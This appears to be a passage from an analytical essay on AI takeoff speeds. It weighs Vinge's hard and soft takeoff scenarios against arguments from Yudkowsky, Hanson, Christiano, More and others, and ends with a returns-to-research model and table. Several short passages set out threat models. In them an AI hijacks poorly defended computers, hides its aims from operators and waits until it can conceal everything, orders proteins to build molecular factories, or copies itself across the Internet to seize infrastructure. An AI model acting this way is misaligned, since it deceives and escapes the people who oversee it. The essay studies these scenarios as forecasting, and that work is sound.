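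Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, though Vinge remembered it as about twenty. Code Red, a worm of 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double. Slammer was faster because the whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for replies. It infected at least 75,000 machines and carried no destructive instructions, but it clogged networks, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Many sites were blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

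So networked software can outrun any human response. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic.

Slammer is good evidence of how fast a finished program can spread. But it copied itself without changing, so it is almost no evidence of how fast a program can become more intelligent. It also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, and its growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for bandwidth.

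An advanced AI model would also be much harder to copy than Slammer. At 100 megabits a second, a good connection for a server in 2003, copying a one-terabyte model once takes about 22 hours, and most of the machines that Slammer infected could not have run it. Modern data centres have much faster links and suitable chips, but they offer far fewer targets.

### Processors in everything

In 1998, Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first but didn't explain how it would happen. Five years earlier, he had imagined that if networks reached into embedded systems everywhere, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened".

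He described this path in more detail in his 2010 talk, by then calling it Digital Gaia. The networks included sensors and devices that act on the world, some of them embedded in people. He pointed to the novels of Karl Schroeder. In one of them, dust motes can evolve an aircraft on the spot when someone asks for one.

This route would probably lead to a very hard takeoff because the hardware is already in place. A superhuman mind in a single laboratory would have to acquire sensors and machinery before it could do much, but capable software that arose in or spread to processors already controlling cars, factories and power grids could act at once.

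The scenario doesn't explain why connecting many simple processors, such as those in thermostats, would make them intelligent together. Small devices also exchange data more slowly than neighbouring chips in a data centre, and the leading AI systems of 2026 came out of data centres, the "big iron" that Vinge contrasted with fine-grained systems. His favourite route looks less likely to produce superhuman intelligence than it did in 1998. Embedded processors would still matter if such an intelligence began elsewhere, because they could let it sense and act on the physical world.

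### How it might begin

In 2005, Vinge sketched three stories of how a singularity might begin, and said there were "probably few you'd want to be a piece of". In one of them, a hard takeoff is the side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". He had already imagined the researchers' reaction in 1993: "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". In the 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, the researchers are deliberately exploring variations on their general theory when one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours.

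In another story the takeoff is a marketing coup, "perhaps inadvertent". Vinge left out the details, but *Hard Takeoff* suggests how it might happen. An AI finds a service with practically unlimited demand and rents a huge amount of computing power. It uses half of that power to provide the service, which pays the bills, and the other half to improve itself. All of this is legal, and the owners are delighted at first.

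The remaining story is about the end of a military arms race. In a 1998 reply to comments, Vinge imagined two states that each believe the first to achieve superintelligence will win a final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology, until the race comes down to a few last hours in which they take enormous risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event". This is the most convincing of the three stories because it explains why people would continue even after they became frightened.

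Vinge compared the warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. After days of snowfall, a mountain guide can tell that a slope is dangerous, but not when it will give way or which skier will set it off. On this view, people might correctly judge that a takeoff was becoming more likely without learning anything useful about when it would happen. Vinge concluded that a hard takeoff was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning". That goes a little too far, because engineers know which cities need stronger buildings even though they can't predict when earthquakes will strike.

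### Spare hardware and the chimpanzee

In September 1998, Yudkowsky said that many leading technologists shared his belief in a very fast singularity. Hanson asked why, if so, he could find no coherent published analysis of it. They debated the question at length in 2008. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his view, each new technology gives people a starting point for others. Yudkowsky expected a jump, and one of his main reasons was what he called a hardware overhang.

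An overhang builds up when computers improve faster than anyone's understanding of how to make them think. Vinge partly made this point in 1993. He expected that writing the software for a mind would take many false starts, so it would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. In that case, the first program that worked would already have a great deal of hardware available to run on.

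*Hard Takeoff* gives the example of an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rents more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement will apply across all the new hardware. Yudkowsky contrasted the slow growth of hominid brains with an AI that might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

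He saw another overhang in speed. The processors of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. They differ by a factor of about 20 million, though a cycle and a firing are very different and a brain has billions of neurons working at once.

Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to argue that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, but only humans build laboratories. General intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful when the last gear is added. He said this was only a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to accumulate.

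Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) added an argument about energy. The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour individuals that used the saved energy elsewhere, such as in their immune systems, and brains would shrink as they became more efficient. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky inferred that better mental algorithms had made additional brain more valuable, and that there was therefore no sign of diminishing returns on the way up to human intelligence.

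This is good evidence against the idea that each step in intelligence must be many times harder than the last, but weaker evidence for a jump just above the human level. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may have come from a single change, the ability to pass knowledge on through language. Yudkowsky listed this among the questions his account had to address. AI systems already have this benefit because they learn from human writing, so they can't gain it again.

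The overhang has also changed since 2008. Developers now use their fast computers to the limit and worry about running short of them, so the machines no longer sit idle for lack of a theory. A better algorithm would still make them all more useful immediately.

### Copies of a researcher

In 2026, people who argue that takeoff would be fast usually start with a more modest machine, an AI system that does AI research about as well as a person. A human researcher takes decades to grow up and train, but a developer with one artificial researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow.

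The chips used to train a model could run a very large number of copies of it, because training takes far more computation than running one copy. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about three times as much computation to learn from a word as to produce one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion words in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same chips could produce about 30 trillion words. A copy working as a researcher and thinking at ten words a second, day and night, would get through about 86 million words in that time, so the chips could support roughly 350,000 such researchers. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real number would be lower, but even a tenth of this estimate would be 35,000 researchers.

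This is a new kind of hardware overhang, since the chips used to train the AI researcher are still available when the training ends. It also relies on having many minds, which Yudkowsky thought a poor substitute for having better ones. He wrote that four chimpanzees don't add up to a human, and that a thousand scientists who have read all the papers in a field between them are not like one scientist who has read them all. Copies of an AI have some advantages over human colleagues, because the developer can try to train what one copy learns into the others.

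Time is the larger difficulty for a takeoff in Vinge's sense. If each better model needs a training run of 100 days, no number of researchers can produce a new generation in 100 hours. Yudkowsky saw that a hard takeoff needs a shortcut, and he supposed that an AI could make large gains with computing power it already had or could quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories. In 2026, it would also have to do without long training runs, perhaps by finding much better ways to use an existing model. If there is no such shortcut, having many artificial researchers makes a takeoff over months or years more plausible. People may well call that "fast", but it is much slower than the takeoff Vinge feared.

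### More's and Sandberg's objections

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had already considered large numbers of fast artificial thinkers in 1998. He had no doubt that AI would reach the human level, and he agreed that speeding it up would probably produce weak superhumanity. But he used Vinge's own example against him, pointing out that a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. Cognitive scientists have human-level intelligence, and they haven't raised themselves to a higher level. More saw no reason why AIs should do better without fundamentally better ideas. He thought that millions of them working together would bring impressive improvements but no sudden break, and that the climb to much greater intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

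Yudkowsky conceded part of this in 2013, writing that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". But he argued that an AI could change itself in ways that humans never could. Humans invented farming, science and computers, yet they couldn't use the gains to enlarge their brains or rewrite the low-level workings of their neurons. He also thought there was plenty of room for improvement, given that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

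One of the first readers of *Hard Takeoff*, who signed as luzr, doubted that an AI could change itself so easily. Luzr expected the code of a real AI to be small and already well optimised, and its mind to be a vast number of learned coefficients that nobody could easily reorganise. That is a fair description of the AI systems of 2026. Another reader answered that it makes no difference whether an AI alters itself or builds a better successor. This is true of how far AI can go, but the difference in speed is large because developers have to train a successor.

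More also thought that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world gradually, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Vinge expected superhuman beings to have their own infrastructure before long, and Yudkowsky suggested how they could get it. An AI works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Some of those laboratories promised delivery in 72 hours, so a single order would use up most of Vinge's 100 hours. AlphaFold, a specialised program from DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 and became a useful research tool. Designing a working molecular factory is evidently a much harder problem.

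Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist, made a different objection in the same debate. He thought that earlier research and prototypes would precede superintelligence and that several groups would compete to develop it, so no one was likely to gain unlimited power over everyone else. The United States had built nuclear weapons first and still could not stop other countries from building them. A small group would also find it hard to get far ahead in every field, because it would lack specialists in most of them.

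Sandberg's objection is a stronger argument against one group dominating than against a fast takeoff, since twenty laboratories could go through a hard takeoff in the same week. Speed also makes a small lead matter more. If the nearest rival is three months behind and the takeoff lasts four days, the rival's prototype is no help during the takeoff. Yudkowsky added, in *How is this not a surface analogy?*, that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, humans could not use them, because nobody can install a better cortical algorithm in a human brain.

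Sandberg was clearly right about the prototypes. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, and a commenter replied that the wait for an AI able to rewrite a textbook on the subject might give people years or decades of warning. AI systems are now visibly moving towards that point. Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff includes a lack of obvious precursors, which is the part that has aged worst. A transition of a few days remains possible, but it could hardly happen without earlier signs.

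### Why Vinge found it hard to be hopeful

Vinge titled one part of his 2005 talk "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing". He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, but said it was "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one. He thought a hard takeoff would resemble a natural disaster, or a literal explosion, more than a social or technological change.

Vinge's hopes for the singularity mostly depended on people having time to act while it was happening. In 1998 he wrote that if there was a soft takeoff, it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like. In a takeoff lasting hours, people would have no time to use their conclusions, just as network operators blocked the Slammer worm only after it had finished spreading.

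Yudkowsky disagreed that speed makes the outcome bad. He thought a hard takeoff could be good or bad depending on the AI's goals, and so on whether its programmers have worked out how to give it the right ones. If he is right, people can still influence how a hard takeoff turns out, but they have to finish that work before it starts. Vinge's comparison with earthquakes implies that nobody can tell them how long they have.

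## The case for a soft takeoff

Vinge expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one. In his September 2005 talk, he referred his audience to two people who predicted a soft takeoff. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his 1999 book *Robot* that machines would advance from about the mental level of a lizard around 2010 to that of a human around 2040, in four generations ten years apart. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, had just published *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045, while people gradually merged with their machines.

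A takeoff this long might leave time to share out the world. In 1998, Vinge mentioned a scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth and "hardball competition" rules everywhere else. But somebody would have to keep the competitors off the Earth, and unenhanced humans would hardly be strong enough.

### Routes that run through people

Several of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence include people as part of the system. This is the main reason to expect these routes to be slow, because better hardware has little effect on how fast people grow up, learn and change their habits.

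Intelligence amplification (IA) is the clearest case of a soft takeoff. In 1993, Vinge argued that any improvement in how people find information or pass it on makes them slightly more intelligent in effect. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also expected IA to be much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a human mind and engineers could add to one without first working out how it does everything.

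Vinge listed projects that would help people follow this route. He wanted programs that let human intuition guide a computer's search through a hard mathematical problem, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He wanted networks that turn a team into something like a single organism, partly by separating members' knowledge from their egos. He also suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

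In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov tried the chess idea in a match where each could consult a chess program. For some years afterwards, a good player with a program could beat the program alone, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. In chess, IA was a stage on the way to AI that lasted perhaps fifteen years. If the same thing happens in scientific research, people will slow the process down only as long as they have something to contribute.

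IA might also turn explosive after a slow and unnoticed start, as Vinge warned in 1998. He didn't explain how, but suppose a brain interface is of little use until it carries information faster than reading and typing, and enormously useful after that. For years its makers sell dull versions to a few enthusiasts. Then one software update takes it past that point, and within a day every user has the benefit, including the engineers designing the next version. This would be a hard takeoff, and nobody would have had reason to expect it, because most of the engineers never thought they were working on superhuman intelligence.

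Biology puts a firmer limit on speed. Vinge discussed direct links between brains and computers in 1993, and thought even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits a second. A novel of half a million characters is about four million bits, so it would take eleven hours over the slower link, longer than most people need to read it. Over the faster link it would take four seconds, but the brain would still have to make sense of it.

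But the optic nerve already carries what the eyes see, and Vinge thought that adding a fast connection to the existing senses would be vastly harder. He wrote that putting a grid of receivers into a fully formed brain "certainly won't do it". The grid might have to be there while the brain was forming, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos and expected no success with IA in the first years. If the method ever worked in humans, each enhanced child would still need more than twenty years to become a researcher. At 25 years per generation, a century allows four rounds of improvement. Genetic enhancement of embryos has the same delay. Treatments for adults could work faster, but Vinge (2010) no longer had much hope for biology in this role and wrote that it "doesn't have legs".

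Vinge was more impressed by the Internet together with its users. In 1993 he thought it was developing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups where the people who ran computers helped one another. He thought the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without this "group mind". Such a mind should grow gradually, as more people join it and learn to use it. But in 2010 Vinge pointed out that the human side can never have more than a few billion members, while the machine side has far more room to grow. As the machines do more of the thinking, this route differs less from AI. So far the Internet has mattered most by supplying the text on which developers trained their AI systems.

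Metaman, the superorganism made up of humanity and its machines, is the only route that Vinge called "gentle" in 1998. He gave no reason, but a fairly obvious one is that the companies, markets and governments that make up Metaman already exist and have to keep working while they change. An essay that Vinge attached to his replies to critics suggests another reason. Competition between companies is much less harsh than evolution among animals, because hardly anyone dies and what the losers know often survives in other companies.

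However, a soft takeoff that is gentle for Metaman may not be gentle for its members. Damien Sullivan, who thought firms were already superhuman, remarked on the Extropians email list that human beings might dissolve into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output. That would not be a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test.

### Slightly worse machines come first

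Paul Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff applies to AI itself, with no people inside it. He set it out in 2018, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over it almost line by line. It has roughly four steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would still transform the world. Economic growth would be almost as fast and military power almost as great.
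3. Developers are trying to make useful systems, so they will put this one to work instead of waiting for a better one.
4. The incredibly intelligent AI therefore arrives in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening".

Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*, because weak systems matter before strong ones exist. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the effects they predict come early only relative to their own date for superintelligence.

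Some historical evidence supports Christiano. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with a graph of British economic output, on which even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve. Many individual technologies also improved without sudden jumps.

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is the obvious counterexample to gradual progress. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a quantity nobody is trying to improve can jump when something else changes. AI developers constantly try to improve usefulness, so he expected it to rise more evenly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change brought a huge gain in generality, so such changes exist and AI developers may find one too.

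I think Yudkowsky is right that such changes are possible, but that doesn't make one likely to come before weaker systems have spread.

Yudkowsky mainly attacked the second step, denying that a machine with 95 per cent of the technology must have close to 95 per cent of the effect. None of the Wright brothers' prototypes, he argued, was simply an aeroplane that flew 80 per cent slower. He also asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much. The Amazon example is weak because online retail tends to reward the biggest shop, whereas a company with the second-best AI model can still find plenty of customers.

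Another of his examples is harder to answer. Suppose an AI aims to do something its operators would forbid. If it can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, they will probably catch it, so it behaves well and waits. If its next version can hide everything, it acts. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behaviour, so a very sudden takeover could happen during a soft takeoff.

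He also thought that weak AI might have little effect on the economy because of bureaucracy. People can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time if approval takes months. On this view, economic output stays on its usual path until some AI can bypass the bureaucracy altogether. Until then, the bureaucracy would also hide how capable AI had become.

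People have put several generations of imperfect AI systems to work since 2021, as Christiano expected. This supports his third step but doesn't yet show that weaker systems will transform the economy before much stronger ones arrive.

### Money, factories and other people

Max More's case for gradual change, even after a sudden superintelligence, led him to expect "a Surge, not a Singularity". It concerns what happens after the machine has had its brilliant idea:

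1. Thinking alone changes nothing outside the computer. The superintelligence needs materials and equipment, and other people own them.
2. To get them it needs money, and it needs the cooperation of people, companies and other machines.
3. Its idea may be wrong, so it has to run experiments and wait for the results.
4. If the idea works, somebody has to build factories and find suppliers before it can have much effect.
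5. By then the superintelligence is part of the economy. It makes its partners a little faster, but mostly has to work at their pace.

More's evidence was the slow effect of computers on productivity. Businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had begun to improve noticeably only in the few years before 1998, as companies reorganised their work around them. He thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and that one or a few would hardly affect the growth of the whole economy. He thought superhuman intelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines. In that case it could spread quickly, though still not fast enough for a singularity.

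The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford had a similar idea, which he called a "resistive term". He argued that nothing works perfectly, and that angry humans might interfere with the power and supplies that superhumans depended on. Vinge expected superhumans to have their own infrastructure. He also thought new technology would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, even where they had invested enormous sums in the old kind. This would weaken More's comparison with business computers, which were neither cheap nor easy to install.

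J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, argued that an AI might choose to work with the rest of the economy. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) explains his argument, an AI that wanted to become a world power by improving itself alone would have to outpace seven billion people, along with all their machines and natural resources, so it would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed. For instance, an AI that is good at designing software can sell software and buy chips without first inventing a better way to make them. The essay grants that an AI could have options that ambitious people lack, such as copying itself across the Internet, but adds that one good way to spread is to become a product that many people want to install.

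Robots could remove much of this friction. More himself made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology when superintelligence arrived. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, and that these robots then run the whole supply chain, from mining and driving trucks to operating factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. An AI that controlled these robots would no longer need to persuade workers or wait for them.

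A superintelligent AI would still have to wait for robots to multiply. Going from a million robots to eight billion, about one for every person alive, takes 13 doublings. That would take 13 years if the robots doubled every year, or 13 months if they doubled every month. To finish within Vinge's 100 hours, they would have to double in less than eight hours, which is hard to imagine for machines made of steel and mined copper.

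Automated laboratories have a similar limit. Robots can run thousands of experiments in parallel, day and night, which removes human delays. But they can't show in a week whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments, however, because it would learn more from each.

The friction argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the physical world could be transformed within days, but a rather weak reason to doubt that it could be transformed within ten or fifteen years. The argument is weaker still if an AI can achieve its goals with existing computers and machines.

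### Social shear

Hal Finney had defended Vinge's argument about faster simulation, but he suggested on the Extropians email list that new ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", after the strain in a material when its layers slide past each other. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends in catastrophe.

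Hanson replied that the rate at which people can absorb change has long limited economic growth, because there have always been many more ideas than anyone could put into practice. If laboratories produce a hundred usable ideas a year and society can take up ten, producing a thousand would only lengthen the backlog.

Hanson's reply works for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't address Finney's worry, which was the gap between people. If one group learns to use five hundred of the thousand ideas while everyone else uses ten, the average won't show the dangerous difference in wealth and military power between them. Vinge thought something like the division between rich and poor countries might appear within cities, perhaps block by block, and would cause acute social strains.

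Altman is much more optimistic about people's ability to keep up. He wrote in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and that so far it was less weird than one might expect. He observed that people who are amazed that a computer can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks that people can adapt to almost anything and that growing wealth will make new policies possible. He says the singularity happens "bit by bit", along a smooth curve of progress that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

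This is a fair description of an exponential curve, which has the same shape from any point on it, so it leaves open how steep the curve is. Altman also writes that AI might let people do ten years' worth of research in a year, "or a month". Ten years in a month is 120 times the normal speed, which is hard to call gentle. He also has an interest in reassuring people, since his company is building the technology they might fear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

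A takeoff can be smooth without being slow. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but steep. The article discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. This is fast, but Vinge would call it a soft takeoff because it takes years.

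Even a sceptic's figures can be extreme, as Hanson's were in 1998. Finney had proposed that computers would come to do most of the world's thinking. Hanson replied that the economy might then double every two years, if total computing power was what mattered and it kept growing at its usual rate. He wasn't sure this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario, but it would make the economy 32 times as large in a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3 per cent annual growth.

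### Steering towards a soft takeoff

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, but that people had some freedom to choose the initial conditions and so influence how it began. In 1993, he compared this influence to the small push that can set off even the largest avalanche, but admitted that it might not be clear which push was the right one.

By September 2005, Vinge had proposed encouraging public research into IA, under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff". Thousands of researchers were already doing this work, many without ever thinking about the singularity, so nobody had to win them over to a cause. IA might also let researchers keep up as events came close to running out of control. Together with the Internet, it could bring in very large numbers of thoughtful people to watch what was happening and give advice.

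Vinge conceded that this "might not slow the transition", which is odd for a soft-takeoff plan. The plan offers a better use of whatever time there is, which would be valuable in a five-year transition but nearly worthless in a four-day one.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis had a more basic objection, similar to the fear of a "sinister elite" in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge paraphrased it as saying that humans would bring "millions of years of bloody baggage" to any upgrade, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted his own chest.

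Vinge accepted everything but the last part, and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Since nobody could ban secret military research into IA, he wanted governments and others to strongly encourage public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from IA as it developed. This was partly for fairness, but he also thought that humanity as a whole was already wiser than any single human, and that technology could draw on this wisdom a little at a time.

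Both remedies address the danger that a few people will become superhuman and rule the rest. They may help, since a million enhanced people can watch one another. But they do nothing about the baggage itself, and those people could still go to war. Another drawback of public research is that military laboratories can read it without publishing their own.

However, Gannis's alternative looks less attractive than it did in 2005. He compared enhanced humans with machines designed to be peaceful. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains much of the same baggage, and their methods for correcting the results are imperfect.

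Vinge himself became more cautious about IA. In 2010 he said that many enthusiasts found it comforting, because people who kept growing smarter might find the singularity as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions. He doubted that extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he noted that it could also come gradually. This is a problem for his plan, because he had recommended IA as a way to a soft takeoff and now thought it might be safe only if the takeoff was soft.

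A slow takeoff can also end badly without anyone becoming violent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, a soft takeoff is more likely than a hard one, but even in a soft one people would eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of AI thinking. They would then have to hand over control to uploaded humans, to AIs they trusted, or to a mixture of both. A slower takeoff would give them more time to decide whom to trust. The essay also suggests that an AI with human-level intelligence might seize control of infrastructure by spreading copies of itself over the Internet, without any sudden rise in intelligence.

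People may not use the extra years well, either. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used Covid as an example. The pandemic came in fairly predictable waves that everyone could see, yet rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own vaccines. He expected governments to react to advanced AI in their own way too, not as people who had worried about it for years would like.

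Vinge's last reason for hope did not depend on governments. In 2010 he suggested that machines might never overcome all their weaknesses compared with biological life. Even if they did, he argued, they should welcome keeping ordinary humans around, because disasters can happen to anyone and humans are "the all-purpose backup". This gives machines a reason to keep some humans alive, but not to keep all eight billion or give them any say in how the world is run.

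## Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down

Much of the disagreement over Vinge's three scenarios is about which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI can do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. If the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, progress accelerates and may end in a hard takeoff. If the two balance, progress continues at a steady pace. If the difficulty grows faster, self-improvement runs down, perhaps before it has produced anything superhuman.

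### The Moore's law exchange of 1998

Yudkowsky gave a simple illustration of acceleration in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he had put online by 1998. Human researchers were doubling the speed of computers about every two years. He asked what would happen once computers as intelligent as people did the research. Their first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing power would reach infinity after four years. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had worked out the same series in 1985.

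Hanson quoted the passage on the Extropians list on 18 September 1998. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he didn't believe it. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computers. He thought the same was true of the number of people working on computer hardware, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He wouldn't expect the doubling time to halve if the industry doubled its research staff the next year.

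In his comment on Vinge's idea, he had argued that this happens because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they have been at a job. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips had also become harder to design.

Hanson also argued that a single gain in thinking speed makes the economy larger without lastingly raising its growth rate. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and faster calculation adds 10 per cent to its output, it grows by about 13 per cent that year and by 3 per cent again the next. This is a good reply to the claim that faster processors are enough by themselves, but it works less well against Yudkowsky's series, where every doubling leads to another gain.

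Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to give a technical argument. He agreed that nobody could justify assuming that the doublings would go on forever, each taking the same amount of thinking time. But he considered the illustration pessimistic because it left out improvements in the quality of thought. In the same message he estimated that, with the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He gave no calculation for this range, which extends from well inside Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff to well outside it.

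Damien Sullivan pointed out that computers were already helping to improve computers. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could have designed current chips without the earlier ones. He expected computers to take over more of the work. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why." This feedback had produced a steady doubling for decades, so whether self-improvement becomes explosive depends on how strong the feedback is.

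### How strong the loop has to be

Economists have a standard way to weigh more research against harder research. Ord takes it from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones and, following other recent work, applies it to AI software. Slightly rearranged, it is:

growth rate = c × (research effort)^a × (efficiency)^(−b)

Efficiency means how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and its growth rate is the proportion by which it rises each year. The constant c only sets the scale.

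The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. If a is 0.6, doubling it raises the growth rate by only about 52 per cent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24 per cent unless the number of researchers grows.

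With these values, a laboratory needs about 59 per cent more research effort after each doubling of efficiency to keep up its pace. While its researchers are people, it has to hire more of them. Once AI systems do all the research, each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises by 100 per cent, which is more than the laboratory needs, so progress accelerates. If b is 0.8, the laboratory needs about 152 per cent more effort but still gets only 100 per cent more, so progress slows down.

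The ratio a/b therefore decides the outcome. Economists who study AI call it the returns to research, or r: the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + a − b, which passes 1 at the same point.)

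Hanson's evidence about Moore's law shows that b is above zero, but acceleration is still possible as long as b is smaller than a. Nicholas Bloom and other economists later supplied the kind of figures Hanson had asked for, estimating that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. An eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings, and density doubled about twenty times over that period, so r comes out near 5. This figure gives researchers too much credit, because chip makers also spent far more on factories and equipment. But it does show that r can be well above 1 even when a huge rise in staff leaves the doubling time unchanged.

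### A soft start with a hard finish

Suppose a laboratory fully automates its research, and the first doubling of efficiency then takes six months. In the table, a stays at 0.6 and b varies. The last three columns give the total time since automation.

| r | b | Second doubling takes | Five doublings | Ten doublings | 28 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 5.2 months | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 3.8 years |
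| 1 | 0.6 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 14 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.9 months | 3.4 years | 10 years | 160 years |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.9 years. With r at 0.75, each takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. Efficiency still rises a thousandfold in ten years, but the following decades bring much less.

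In the accelerating case, the first doubling to take less than 100 hours comes after 28 others, about a month before the end. By the figures Vinge gave in 2005, the whole transition is a soft takeoff because it lasts years. Yet someone who began paying attention in the last month would see the sort of event he called a hard takeoff, except that it would have had plenty of obvious precursors. The early pace of a takeoff is therefore a poor guide to how it ends.

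The hard finish takes 28 doublings, which would make the software about 268 million times as efficient as it was at the start. Nobody knows whether that is possible. If the limit were a millionfold improvement, growth would stop after about 3.6 years. The last doubling would take around 13 days, which is alarming but not a hard takeoff in Vinge's sense.

The table also shows that the three cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes 5.2, 6 or 6.9 months, and measurements of AI progress are hardly precise enough to tell these apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When this number is above 1, gains compound from one development cycle to the next. A laboratory can pass that point before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also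 be very fast while the number is below 1 if, for instance, the laboratory keeps buying chips.

### The time it takes to go round

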